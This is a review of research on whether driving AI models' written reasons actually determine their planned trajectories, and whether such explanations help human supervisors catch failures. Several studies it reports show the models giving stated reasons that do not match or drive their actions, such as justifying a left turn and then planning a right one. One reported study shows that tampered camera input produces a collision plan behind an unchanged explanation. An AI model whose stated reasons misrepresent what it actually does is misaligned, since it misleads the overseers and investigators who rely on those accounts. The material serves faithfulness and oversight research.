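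## Tests of whether the written reasons drive the car

If a model's written reasons guide its driving, a version that never learned to write them should drive worse. Song, Huai and colleagues tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (October 2025) by training driving models with and without reasoning, images and other information.

### Training a model without reasons

DriveMind, the dataset built for the purpose, contains about 50,000 scenes from recorded drives. Each scene has camera images, the human driver's path, and a text giving the "priors", which are the car's current motion, recent positions and route. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each scene, with the driver's later path as one of its inputs. Alpamayo's annotators, by contrast, could cite only causes from before the driver acted.

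The team trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on this data with different parts left out. The table shows their planning scores out of 100 over three seconds, first on recordings and then in a simulator where the car's movements affected what happened next.

| Version | Recordings | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and priors | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
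| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning and images, priors without recent positions | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Reasoning and images | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference, and neither did leaving out both the reasoning and the images. Song and colleagues conclude that the model plans mainly from the priors and that its reasoning is a by-product of training.

But the version without images scored 92.92, which also exposes a weakness in the test. Few of the scenes can depend on what is on the road, since most cars carry on much as before for three seconds, so reasoning about the road has little chance to help. The results are good evidence that reasoning is unnecessary in routine driving, but weak evidence about whether it helps when, for example, a girl steps out from a queue of cars.

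Comparing separately trained models also cannot show whether any one of them uses its own text, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. Song and colleagues therefore took the model trained with reasoning and replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene. The score on recordings barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39, but it also barely changed, to 92.36, when they replaced the images with contradictory ones. A score can also stay the same when the path changes, for example if the car passes a cone on the other side.

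In their most telling experiment, they mirrored the car's recent positions, so that a car which had been moving left appeared to have been moving right, and kept the images and current motion the same. In every output they inspected from a version with extra reinforcement learning, the text and the plan disagreed. For instance, the model would write a correct reason for a left turn and then plan a right turn. Mirroring the positions had changed the plan but not the reason, so the reason cannot have determined which way the car turned.

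### Changing the words but not the images

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited the reasoning that each of four published models had written for a scene. Each model then planned a trajectory from the edited text, with the same images, recent motion and random seed. They describe the DriveMind study as a comparison of training methods and do not mention that study's swapped decisions. Their test measures the effect of the words more directly, because they measured how far the trajectory moved rather than how well it scored.

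The four models connect words to motion in three ways. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its trajectory as one sequence of tokens. ORION's planner receives a list of numbers from the language model instead of the text. In Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, a separate decoder receives stored values for both the words and the images.

Manalu and colleagues made five kinds of edit:

| Edit | Change to the text | Example |
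|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove it | Nothing remains |
| Filler | Replace it with meaningless marks of the same length | Lines of full stops |
| Swap | Insert a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes speeding up to follow a car |
| Mistake | Have a language model rewrite the decision | Steering left around a truck on the right becomes steering right around a truck on the left |
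| Negate | Reverse the decision with a fixed template | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the road is clear |

A model may react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

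Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory planned from the original text, $a_T$ is the one planned from the edited text, and $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If a "mistake" edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the net effect of changing the meaning is 0.6 metres.

To put these distances on a common scale, the team blanked each model's camera images and measured how far the trajectory moved. For Alpamayo-1.5, it moved 3.28 metres. The "mistake" edit had the largest net effect on that model, 0.639 metres, which is about 19% of the 3.28 metres. The table gives the other net effects in the same way.

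| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Removing the written reasoning or replacing it with meaningless text affected AutoVLA and ORION much more than replacing it with text that gave a different decision. One likely reason is that they were never trained without some reasoning to work from.

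Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but all three edits that changed the decision moved the trajectory noticeably. The model could apparently produce much the same plan from the images and recent motion alone, but a contradictory sentence could still change it. Its written reasoning therefore has some influence, which is more than Song and colleagues found in their own model.

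The formula measures distance but not direction. If the edited text calls for a move to the left and the car slows down instead, the net effect can be as large as if it had moved left. The 0.639 metres therefore doesn't show that Alpamayo-1.5 did what the edited text said.

### Is camera blanking a fair yardstick?

An edit to the text changes only one decision, while blanking the cameras removes everything the model can see. How far the trajectory should move also depends on the decision. Suppose the original text has the car move half a metre to the right within its lane, and the edit changes "right" to "left". A car that followed the edit completely would end up at most 1 metre from its original path. That is 30% of the 3.28-metre shift from blanking the cameras, so 19% would be a large effect.

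Now suppose the edit changes "keep going" to "stop". Over Alpamayo's 6.4-second plan, a car travelling at 10 metres a second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared would be, on average, 18 metres from where it would have been had it kept going. That is more than five times the effect of blanking the cameras, so 19% would mean that the new text had almost no effect on the car. The published averages mix decisions about speed and steering, so a reader cannot tell which interpretation is closer to the truth.

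Blank images are also unlike anything a car normally receives. Manalu and colleagues do not say whether they used black, grey or random pixels for these images, or whether the model wrote new reasoning for them. The choice could change the scale, just as the choice of patch can change a heat map. They also give no margins of error for the averages.

A better measure would compare the car's trajectory with the one that matches the edited sentence. An effect of 0% would then mean that the edit had not changed the car's trajectory, and 100% that the car had followed the matching trajectory exactly.

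*CausalDriveBench* (September 2026) came closer to this by using extreme instructions, inserting reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene. Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly identical trajectories whenever it had either the images or its recent motion, and the study found no measurable influence from the reasons. This result may still be compatible with the 14% to 19% found by Manalu and colleagues, because a shift of 0.64 metres would be easy to overlook between trajectories that should be many metres apart.

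*CausalDriveBench* goes too far in concluding that current models produce their reasoning in parallel with the trajectory, not before it. Alpamayo's decoder receives the stored values for the words of the reasoning, and the test shows only that these values have little effect on the trajectory.

### Removing the object named in the reason

Editing the text cannot show whether the object it mentions affected the car, so Manalu and colleagues edited the images. They used an image editor to replace the object that a model had named as important, such as a stopped truck, with plausible background. The editor also removed shadows and reflections that might have revealed the object. People checked the results, and the final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote new reasoning and planned a new trajectory.

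The new reasoning never treated the removed object as present, but the trajectory did not always match the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 originally wrote that it was moving right because of a truck on the left. With the truck removed, it wrote that it was moving left because of a vehicle coming from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of these failures but do not count them, so it is unclear how common they are.

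When a truck is removed from the images, a model can pass the test of no longer mentioning it simply by describing the images correctly. The trajectory is more informative. If it stays the same without the truck, either the truck was not the cause or something else in the scene was enough to produce the same motion.

Researchers at Mercedes-Benz have automated this kind of test. In Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar's *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), a model answers a question about an image and explains its answer. The procedure then has four steps:

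1. Record the answer and the explanation.
2. Have a language model list the visual details that the explanation cites.
3. Edit the image to change one of these details, for example by turning a yellow traffic light green.
4. Ask the original question again, and have a language model judge the new answer and explanation.

An explanation scores 1 for a detail if the new answer fits the edit and the new explanation also reflects it, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the average over all the details:

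$$\mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{PCS}_i \cdot \mathrm{NCC}_i$$

where PCS is the mark for the answer, NCC is the mark for the explanation and $k$ is the number of details. If an explanation cites three details and only two pass both parts, it scores 0.67.

Over 120 examples, the average scores of five models ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores depended heavily on the language model that extracted the details and judged the answers. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3 in this role lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.674 to 0.555. Changing the image editor affected the scores much less.

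Ding and colleagues tested answers to everyday questions about pictures, not driving. A car maker could adapt the method by measuring in step 4 how the trajectory changes, which would also make the method rely less on a language model's judgement. The adapted method would still need to remove objects in combination as well as one at a time.

### Stated direction and actual direction

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited reasoning with its trajectory. In scenes where the text committed the car to the left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) from DriveLM and 66 of 74 (89%) from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected by chance.

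The figures for Alpamayo may be less damning than they look, because a trajectory's endpoint is a poor guide to a small sideways move. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo gives its positions relative to the car's starting position and heading. Suppose the car follows a left-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres at 10 metres a second. In 6.4 seconds it travels 64 metres and ends about 10 metres to the left of its original line of travel. If it also moves half a metre to the right within its lane to avoid a barrier, it still ends well to the left, so the endpoint test would count its stated move to the right as false.

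Even on a straight road, the car might pass the barrier and return to the middle of the lane before the 6.4 seconds are up. If most sideways moves are small and roads bend left and right equally often, a model's words would match its endpoints only about half the time, even if it always did what it wrote. The results for both Alpamayo models fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the words had nothing to do with the steering.

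AutoVLA may have had an easier test. On DriveLM, its typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of its stated moves were turns at junctions. For Alpamayo-1.5, the gap was 0.01 metres. AutoVLA's written reasons also specified left or right in fewer of the PhysicalAI-AV scenes than those of either Alpamayo model, perhaps because they include only larger moves.

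*WorkDrive* (2026) trains a model for roadworks and rewards it when the stated direction matches the average curvature of its trajectory. This works for turns, but a car that moves sideways within its lane steers one way and then the other, so the two curves nearly cancel in the average. Measuring the car's distance from the centre of the lane as it passes a barrier would be more reliable.

AutoVLA's results also show that agreement between the text and the motion is weak evidence that the text drives the car. Its trajectories usually went in the direction it had stated, but swapping in a decision from another scene moved them only 1% to 4% as much as blanking the cameras did. The images and the driving instruction could have determined both the text and the motion. A passenger could use the text to predict which way the car will turn, but not to find out why.

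### Which training stage was tested?

NVIDIA's reward for agreement between words and motion was meant to prevent mismatches like these. The Alpamayo-R1 results are not evidence that the reward failed, because the published model was not trained with reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's documentation. Manalu and colleagues correctly describe the model as trained only by imitation.

Alpamayo-1.5 underwent reinforcement learning, and Manalu and colleagues treat it as otherwise identical to Alpamayo-R1. If it were, any difference between the two would be due to this training. But according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), Alpamayo-1.5 also has a newer vision-language model and accepts navigation instructions. Reinforcement learning or the other changes may have made it more sensitive to the content of its text.

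Manalu and colleagues did not test the larger Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* reports that this model was also trained with reinforcement learning, but that is not evidence that its written reasons control its driving.

### Pinocchio's five checks

Rewarding a model when its words match its motion leaves the rest of its reasoning unchecked. In July 2026, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, including Marco Pavone of NVIDIA, proposed a stricter reward in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*

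They first compared Alpamayo's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The training often brought the trajectory closer to the human driver's even when a human annotator judged the reasoning unchanged or worse.

For their own model, the team divided the reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre. Five checks cover the links between the stages:

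1. Does the description match the images?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the trajectory carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the trajectory fit the justification?

A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. Suppose the model describes a fallen tree in its lane, explains that the next lane is clear, names a lane change and plans one. The trace passes every check, but the model may have computed the trajectory directly from the images, without using the text it wrote. Foutter and colleagues therefore call consistency "necessary but not sufficient" for faithfulness.

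They define a faithful model as one in which each stage determines the next, but their argument that such a model must pass the checks also assumes that each stage is a sensible conclusion from the one before. A car could fail the checks and still give its true reason. If it mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes "pedestrian ahead" and brakes because of those words, the explanation is faithful even though the description is wrong. An investigator would want to keep that trace because it identifies the error.

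Pinocchio is a model that runs the five checks automatically. The team trained it on judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority judgement of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. They then used Pinocchio's results as a reward in training a driving model, and compared this with other rewards on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Traces that pass all five checks | Average distance from human path |
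|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for matching the human path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for matching reference reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio and path rewards | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Foutter and colleagues claim gains of 4% and 18%, which are percentage-point increases from 57.5% and 43.4%, respectively, to 61.4%. On scenes from the United States, where the training data came from, the gains were 2.4 and 17.4 points. Pinocchio's advantage came from the two checks that involve the trajectory. The model rewarded for matching reference reasoning did better at describing the scene and drawing a justification from it.

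Gemini also scored these results. Pinocchio was trained to imitate Gemini's judgements, so a model trained to score well with Pinocchio may have had an advantage. The gain over the path reward is probably too large to come entirely from this advantage, but the smaller gain is less certain.

The scores also cannot show whether the written reasoning began to control the driving. One comparison model received a reward based on swapping its reasoning, which is closer to a test of cause and effect. Only 43.9% of its traces passed all five checks, almost the same as with the path reward alone. But the reasoning could have gained influence over the driving without the traces becoming more consistent.

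Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add rare hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The reasoning and the trajectory were both appropriate to the hazard, and consistent with each other, in 7.6% of scenes for the Pinocchio model and 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes compared with three, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 produced a written plan to yield to a cyclist but a trajectory that steered without slowing down.

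### The same words with different actions

A written reason can also stay the same while the action changes. In *Say the Same, Act Differently* (November 2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues showed that deliberately tampering with camera input could make Alpamayo plan a collision while its written reason stayed the same word for word. They conclude that an unchanged reason does not guarantee a safe action and that a monitor must check the planned motion itself.

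The researchers gave a separate language model only Alpamayo's written reasons from 1,181 video clips of ordinary driving and had it predict whether the car planned to stop. The model was right in 84.3% of cases. However, the car planned to stop in only 24.5% of clips, so always predicting no stop would have been right 75.5% of the time. The reasons contained useful information, but less than the 84.3% suggests.

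The 1,181 clips had only 258 different reasons. In 36.9% of clips, the reason given also appeared in another clip with the opposite outcome. The most common reason, keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips in which the car planned to travel from 10 to 208 metres. That reason might be true in every case, but it is too vague to explain why the car stopped in one clip and drove on in another.

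### What a trace can be used for

A trace that fails these tests is still useful for debugging and for searching recordings, provided that developers check its description against the images.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how a monitor can compare the words with the motion while the car is driving. A mismatch suggests that something is wrong even if the words have no influence on the car. But false alarms could be a serious problem. In the German scenes, the model trained with Pinocchio failed the check between manoeuvre and trajectory 17.5% of the time, as judged by Gemini, so a car that slowed down after every failure would do so for about one plan in six.

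Safety assessors and crash investigators need evidence that the trace, or at least the object it names, caused the action.

To test whether the words control a decision, researchers could change the words and the images separately:

| Images | Text given to the model | If the text decides | If the images decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the road | Brake for the child | Brakes | Brakes |
| Child in the road | Keep going, the road is clear | Keeps going | Brakes |
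| No child | Brake for the child | Brakes | Keeps going |
| No child | Keep going, the road is clear | Keeps going | Keeps going |

Only the two rows where the text and images conflict can distinguish the two explanations. Tests of whether a model's own words match its motion mostly cover the other two rows, where both explanations predict the same result.

Researchers could reasonably treat the trace as a cause of the decision if the car followed the text in the conflicting cases, by about as much as the text called for, and if paraphrases had little effect. To accept the child as the reason for braking, they would also need to remove the child from the scene and let the model write a new trace freely. Both the text and the trajectory should then change, while removing objects that the original trace did not mention should make little difference. These results would have to hold in rare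 and dangerous scenes, not just on average over routine driving, because the decision and its trace matter most in those scenes. They would also have to hold for the same version of the model that drives the car.

A car that passed the conflict test completely would drive towards a child whenever its text failed to mention her, and few people would want such a car. A designer might reasonably let the images override the text in an emergency. This would make the car safer, but its trace could then be false in those cases, so an investigator would need a record of when the override occurred.

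## Experiments on whether explanations help people supervise

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help a supervisor who reads it too late, misunderstands it or has stopped looking at the display. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens. But asking people how an explanation makes them feel is much easier than testing whether it would help them stop a car from hitting a pedestrian.

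### Wrong explanations for good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each video showed an event such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. A computer voice and a line of text on the dashboard explained what the car was doing and why.

Each participant saw nine events, and saw each of them with three different explanations:

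- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The car drove identically in all three versions. The team left three of the 27 events out of the analysis because the car had made small mistakes in them, such as speeding.

After each video, participants rated how comfortable they would feel relying on the car in that situation, how satisfied they were with the explanation, and how confident they were in the car's driving ability. They also chose between relying on the car and taking control. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The last two columns give the drop from the accurate version, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between events.

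| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason | Drop, wrong reason | Drop, wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 | 1.08 | 1.85 |
| Preference to rely on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 | 3.24 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 | 1.46 | 2.29 |

All the drops were statistically significant. The preference scores are rescaled percentages, so people chose to rely on the car 36.5% of the time after an accurate explanation and 16% when both parts were wrong. When an explanation misstated the action, satisfaction and confidence were almost half a point lower if the announced action would have caused a crash.

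Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower when only the explanation had changed, but this could be a sensible inference. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have confused the two, and may make a worse mistake later. The inference depends on the explanation being faithful. If the error came from a separate text generator, participants gave good driving a lower rating because of a mistake the driving system didn't make.

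The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether accurate explanations are better than none. Participants also saw the same event three times, which probably made the errors easier to notice.

None of the four outcomes measures whether a person would catch a failure. Comfort, satisfaction and confidence are feelings or opinions, and the preference for taking control was hypothetical, since it had no effect on the video. The car also never failed. A fluent but false explanation could raise all four scores while making a supervisor less watchful.

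People can also prefer explanations that help them less. Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues, in which drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting but drove more safely when they heard both what it was doing and why.

### Details that reveal a car's mistakes

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, asked whether passengers are better off with vague explanations, which can hide a car's mistakes. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the explanations used general words such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign". On the other two, they named the type of vehicle or the colour of the light, which revealed any errors. On one of these, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, and on the other, 12 of the 24 were. None of the errors affected the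 driving.

Participants rated their feelings on a seven-point scale. They could also press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average | Vague | Detailed, few errors | Detailed, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

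Anxiety and the number of button presses were significantly higher on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. The wish to take over was significantly higher on that ride than on the vague ride, but not significantly higher than on the ride with few errors.

The paper's results show that passengers became more anxious when they heard many mistakes, even harmless ones. Its abstract also says that passengers felt safer with detailed explanations when errors were rare, and less safe with vague ones, but the researchers' test found no significant difference between the two averages (4.93 and 4.89).

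A supervisor may need the information that upset these passengers. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking the car's decisions because so much of what it announced was wrong. Constant checking makes a taxi ride less enjoyable, but a safety driver should do it when a car keeps confusing pedestrians with cyclists. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that knowing about such errors could also help remote operators recognise when to take control.

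The experiment could not test this because participants were not allowed to take over. The button presses are also hard to interpret, but even if every press on the third ride was a response to a wrong explanation, participants reacted to fewer than half of the 12 errors.

### What a supervision test should measure

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to do this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices that the system is behaving wrongly and decides whether to overrule it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

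Serious harm is too rare to tally in most experiments, so researchers need measures closer to the supervisor's task. Each of these measures can mislead when used alone.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures | How well interventions separate failures from normal operation | A good score can hide slow or clumsy responses |
| False alarms | Share of normal events in which the person intervenes | A person who never intervenes has none |
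| Time to respond | Time from the first sign of failure to an effective action | A fast swerve can cause a crash |
| Workload | Ratings of effort, or performance on a second task | It can be low because the person has stopped watching |
| Appropriate reliance | How often the person follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong | An overall average can hide missed failures if the system is usually right |

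Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people can trust a system without checking its advice, or rely on one they don't trust because they have no choice. Frequent reliance isn't always appropriate, either. If a car handles 999 of 1,000 hazards correctly and its supervisor never touches the controls, the supervisor makes the right choice 99.9% of the time but misses the only failure.

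Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies from 2018 onwards that objectively measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. Interventions meant to improve it, such as explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

Another useful test is to ask people to predict what the car will do next, because someone who expects the car to brake will notice sooner if it doesn't. Unlike the AXIS experiment, in which a language model made the predictions, this test would need human participants and scenes in which the car is about to make a mistake.

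### More interventions without better judgement

An explanation can make people intervene more often by helping them recognise failures or by making them more suspicious of everything the car does. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which separates these two effects.

An intervention counts as a hit if the car is failing and as a false alarm if it is not. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well the supervisor tells the two situations apart. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people sorting images into hazardous and safe ones, gives the formula:

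$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$Z$ converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies, so 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A supervisor with 80% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a sensitivity of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. Someone who intervened equally often whether or not the car was failing would score zero.

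A second number, the criterion $c$, describes how much evidence of trouble the supervisor needs before intervening:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Z(\text{hit rate}) + Z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big]$$

A negative value means that the supervisor intervenes readily. These invented results show how three kinds of explanation could affect the same supervisor:

| Explanation | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
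|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Alarming | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Reassuring | 66% | 10% | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| Informative | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The alarming explanation might print "uncertain object ahead" at nearly every junction. The supervisor then catches more failures but also interrupts far more normal driving, so sensitivity hardly changes. A study that tested only failures would show the share caught rising from 80% to 90%, and could not distinguish this explanation from the informative one.

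The difference matters more when failures are rare. Suppose a supervisor watches the car deal with 10,000 hazards, and the car fails at ten of them. With no explanation, the supervisor catches eight failures and intervenes needlessly 1,998 times. With the alarming explanation, the supervisor catches nine failures but intervenes needlessly about 3,400 times. Some of those 1,400 extra interventions could cause a crash, for example if the supervisor brakes hard in front of a lorry.

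People given the informative explanation would also catch nine, but they would intervene needlessly about 1,000 times. That is still far too many for real traffic, so people supervising a car that seldom fails need very high sensitivity.

Kaufman's study measures only false alarms, because the car drove properly every time. People wanted to take control in 63.5% of answers after accurate explanations and in 84% when both parts of the explanation were wrong. Without driving failures for comparison, we can't tell whether errors in the explanations improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious.

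*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, proposes that a longer trace of written reasoning might make errors harder to spot by looking rigorous, or invite more doubt because it contains more steps to question. The first effect would lower sensitivity, and the second would shift the criterion. Tests on people would be needed to find out which effect a driving model's traces have on a human supervisor.

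### Drivers whose car has missed a hazard

Much of the research on drivers starts with a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover time depends on what else the driver is doing, the traffic and the urgency of the situation. It can also differ substantially between real cars and simulators.

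*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the oncoming lane is less safe than one who takes two seconds and brakes smoothly behind the obstacle. Researchers therefore also measure steering, braking, distance from the obstacle and time to collision.

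*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers with better situation awareness, meaning they knew more about what was happening on the road, looked up and switched driving mode sooner after a request to take over. But situation awareness added little to the prediction of takeover time once the analysis included another measure of the driver's state.

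A car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no reason to request a takeover, and the safety driver in Tempe received no useful warning either. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied such silent failures in a simulator with 48 drivers. The drivers had a head-up display, which projects information onto their view of the road, and the team divided them among four versions:

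1. No explanation.
2. Coloured boxes and labels for the objects the car had detected.
3. A green line showing the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping.
4. The boxes and the planned path together.

Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian walking out from behind a parked vehicle. The display gave no alarm. Its only clues were a missing box, a planned path that ran through the hazard, or both. Half of the hazards were visible from the start. The other half were hidden, but something visible hinted at them, such as the parked vehicle.

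Wang and colleagues report that the displays improved takeovers largely by improving situation awareness. The boxes improved awareness the most, while the planned path increased trust the most. A manufacturer that chose its display by asking drivers which one they trusted could therefore pick the one that helped them less in understanding the road.

This experiment is much closer to real supervision than rating videos, because drivers had to notice a failure and act. Its displays also resemble what a modular car could show from its object list and trajectory. However, the researchers controlled the displays and made sure they revealed the failure. A real car could draw a box around a pedestrian and still predict her path wrongly, or draw a planned path that later changes.

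The design also limits the evidence. Each combination of display and day or night driving had about six drivers. All six hazards were failures, so responses to them can't show how often a driver would needlessly take over from a car that was about to brake. Drivers may also have become more alert after the first failure.

### When people check a drone system's advice

Research on uncrewed vehicles more often tests how people respond to both correct and incorrect advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two air, ground or sea vehicles for 200 simulated missions. A program recommended one based on the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and it was right 75% of the time.

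For half of the missions, the students saw only how much weight the program gave to each factor. For the other half, they also saw how it had calculated its recommendation and how conditions such as the weather would affect each vehicle. With the fuller explanation, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. They also trusted the program more, though the other results were better evidence that the explanation had helped.

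About half of the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This made no overall difference to their performance. When the program was less confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, as one would expect if they had shifted their criterion for accepting advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem among pilots who received advice about ice on their aircraft. Information about the system's confidence made the pilots less likely to follow its advice blindly, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

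Several earlier studies found less benefit from explaining the advice. In two studies by Tatasciore and co-authors, fuller explanations helped people tell good advice from bad but also made them more inclined to agree with the advice. The explanations helped people more in accepting good advice than in rejecting bad advice. Bhaskara and colleagues found that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong when it was explained. A vivid, detailed explanation may make a bad plan look well considered.

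Whether explanations help also depends on how reliable the system is. Tatasciore and colleagues report that, in work by Gegoff and colleagues, fuller explanations helped people reject wrong advice from an unreliable system but did not reduce their acceptance of wrong advice from a highly reliable one. People may not have checked the highly reliable system's explanations carefully. Supervisors of a self-driving car could become similarly complacent after months of good driving, and explanations may then help them least.

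In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the recommendation from the information behind it. The information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though people seemed to study it more closely without one. The researchers had expected the information to help more when people had to choose without a recommendation.

Some evidence comes from tasks that require a physical response. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, reports that operators started steering drones away from hazards sooner when the systems were more transparent. Steering a drone is closer to driving than choosing a vehicle for a mission is, though a drone operator at a screen may still have more time to react than someone in a car.

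### Remote operators start without the scene in mind

A remote operator often connects only after a car asks for help. In interviews for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), an expert said that remote operation pays only if operators do other work while they wait, such as monitoring the fleet. When they connect, they have to understand an unfamiliar street before they can judge what the car proposes. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) adds that remote operators can't feel the car's movement or hear its surroundings.

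Research in 2025 concentrated on giving these operators better controls. *Guiding, not Driving* tested a touch interface with 14 experts, where the operator selects a high-level command and the car does the driving. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 participants use three methods to guide cars past roadworks, with up to four cars requesting help at once. Such interfaces can help an operator carry out a decision, but these experiments did not set out to test whether an explanation helps the operator see that the car is wrong.

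Researchers could base a test on the school-bus error in Austin. They could ask operators whether a bus has active signals, and show some operators what the car's perception system has detected, which would sometimes be wrong. They could count the errors that operators catch and the correct detections that they reject, and measure how long operators take when several cars are waiting.

### Showing evidence or showing an answer

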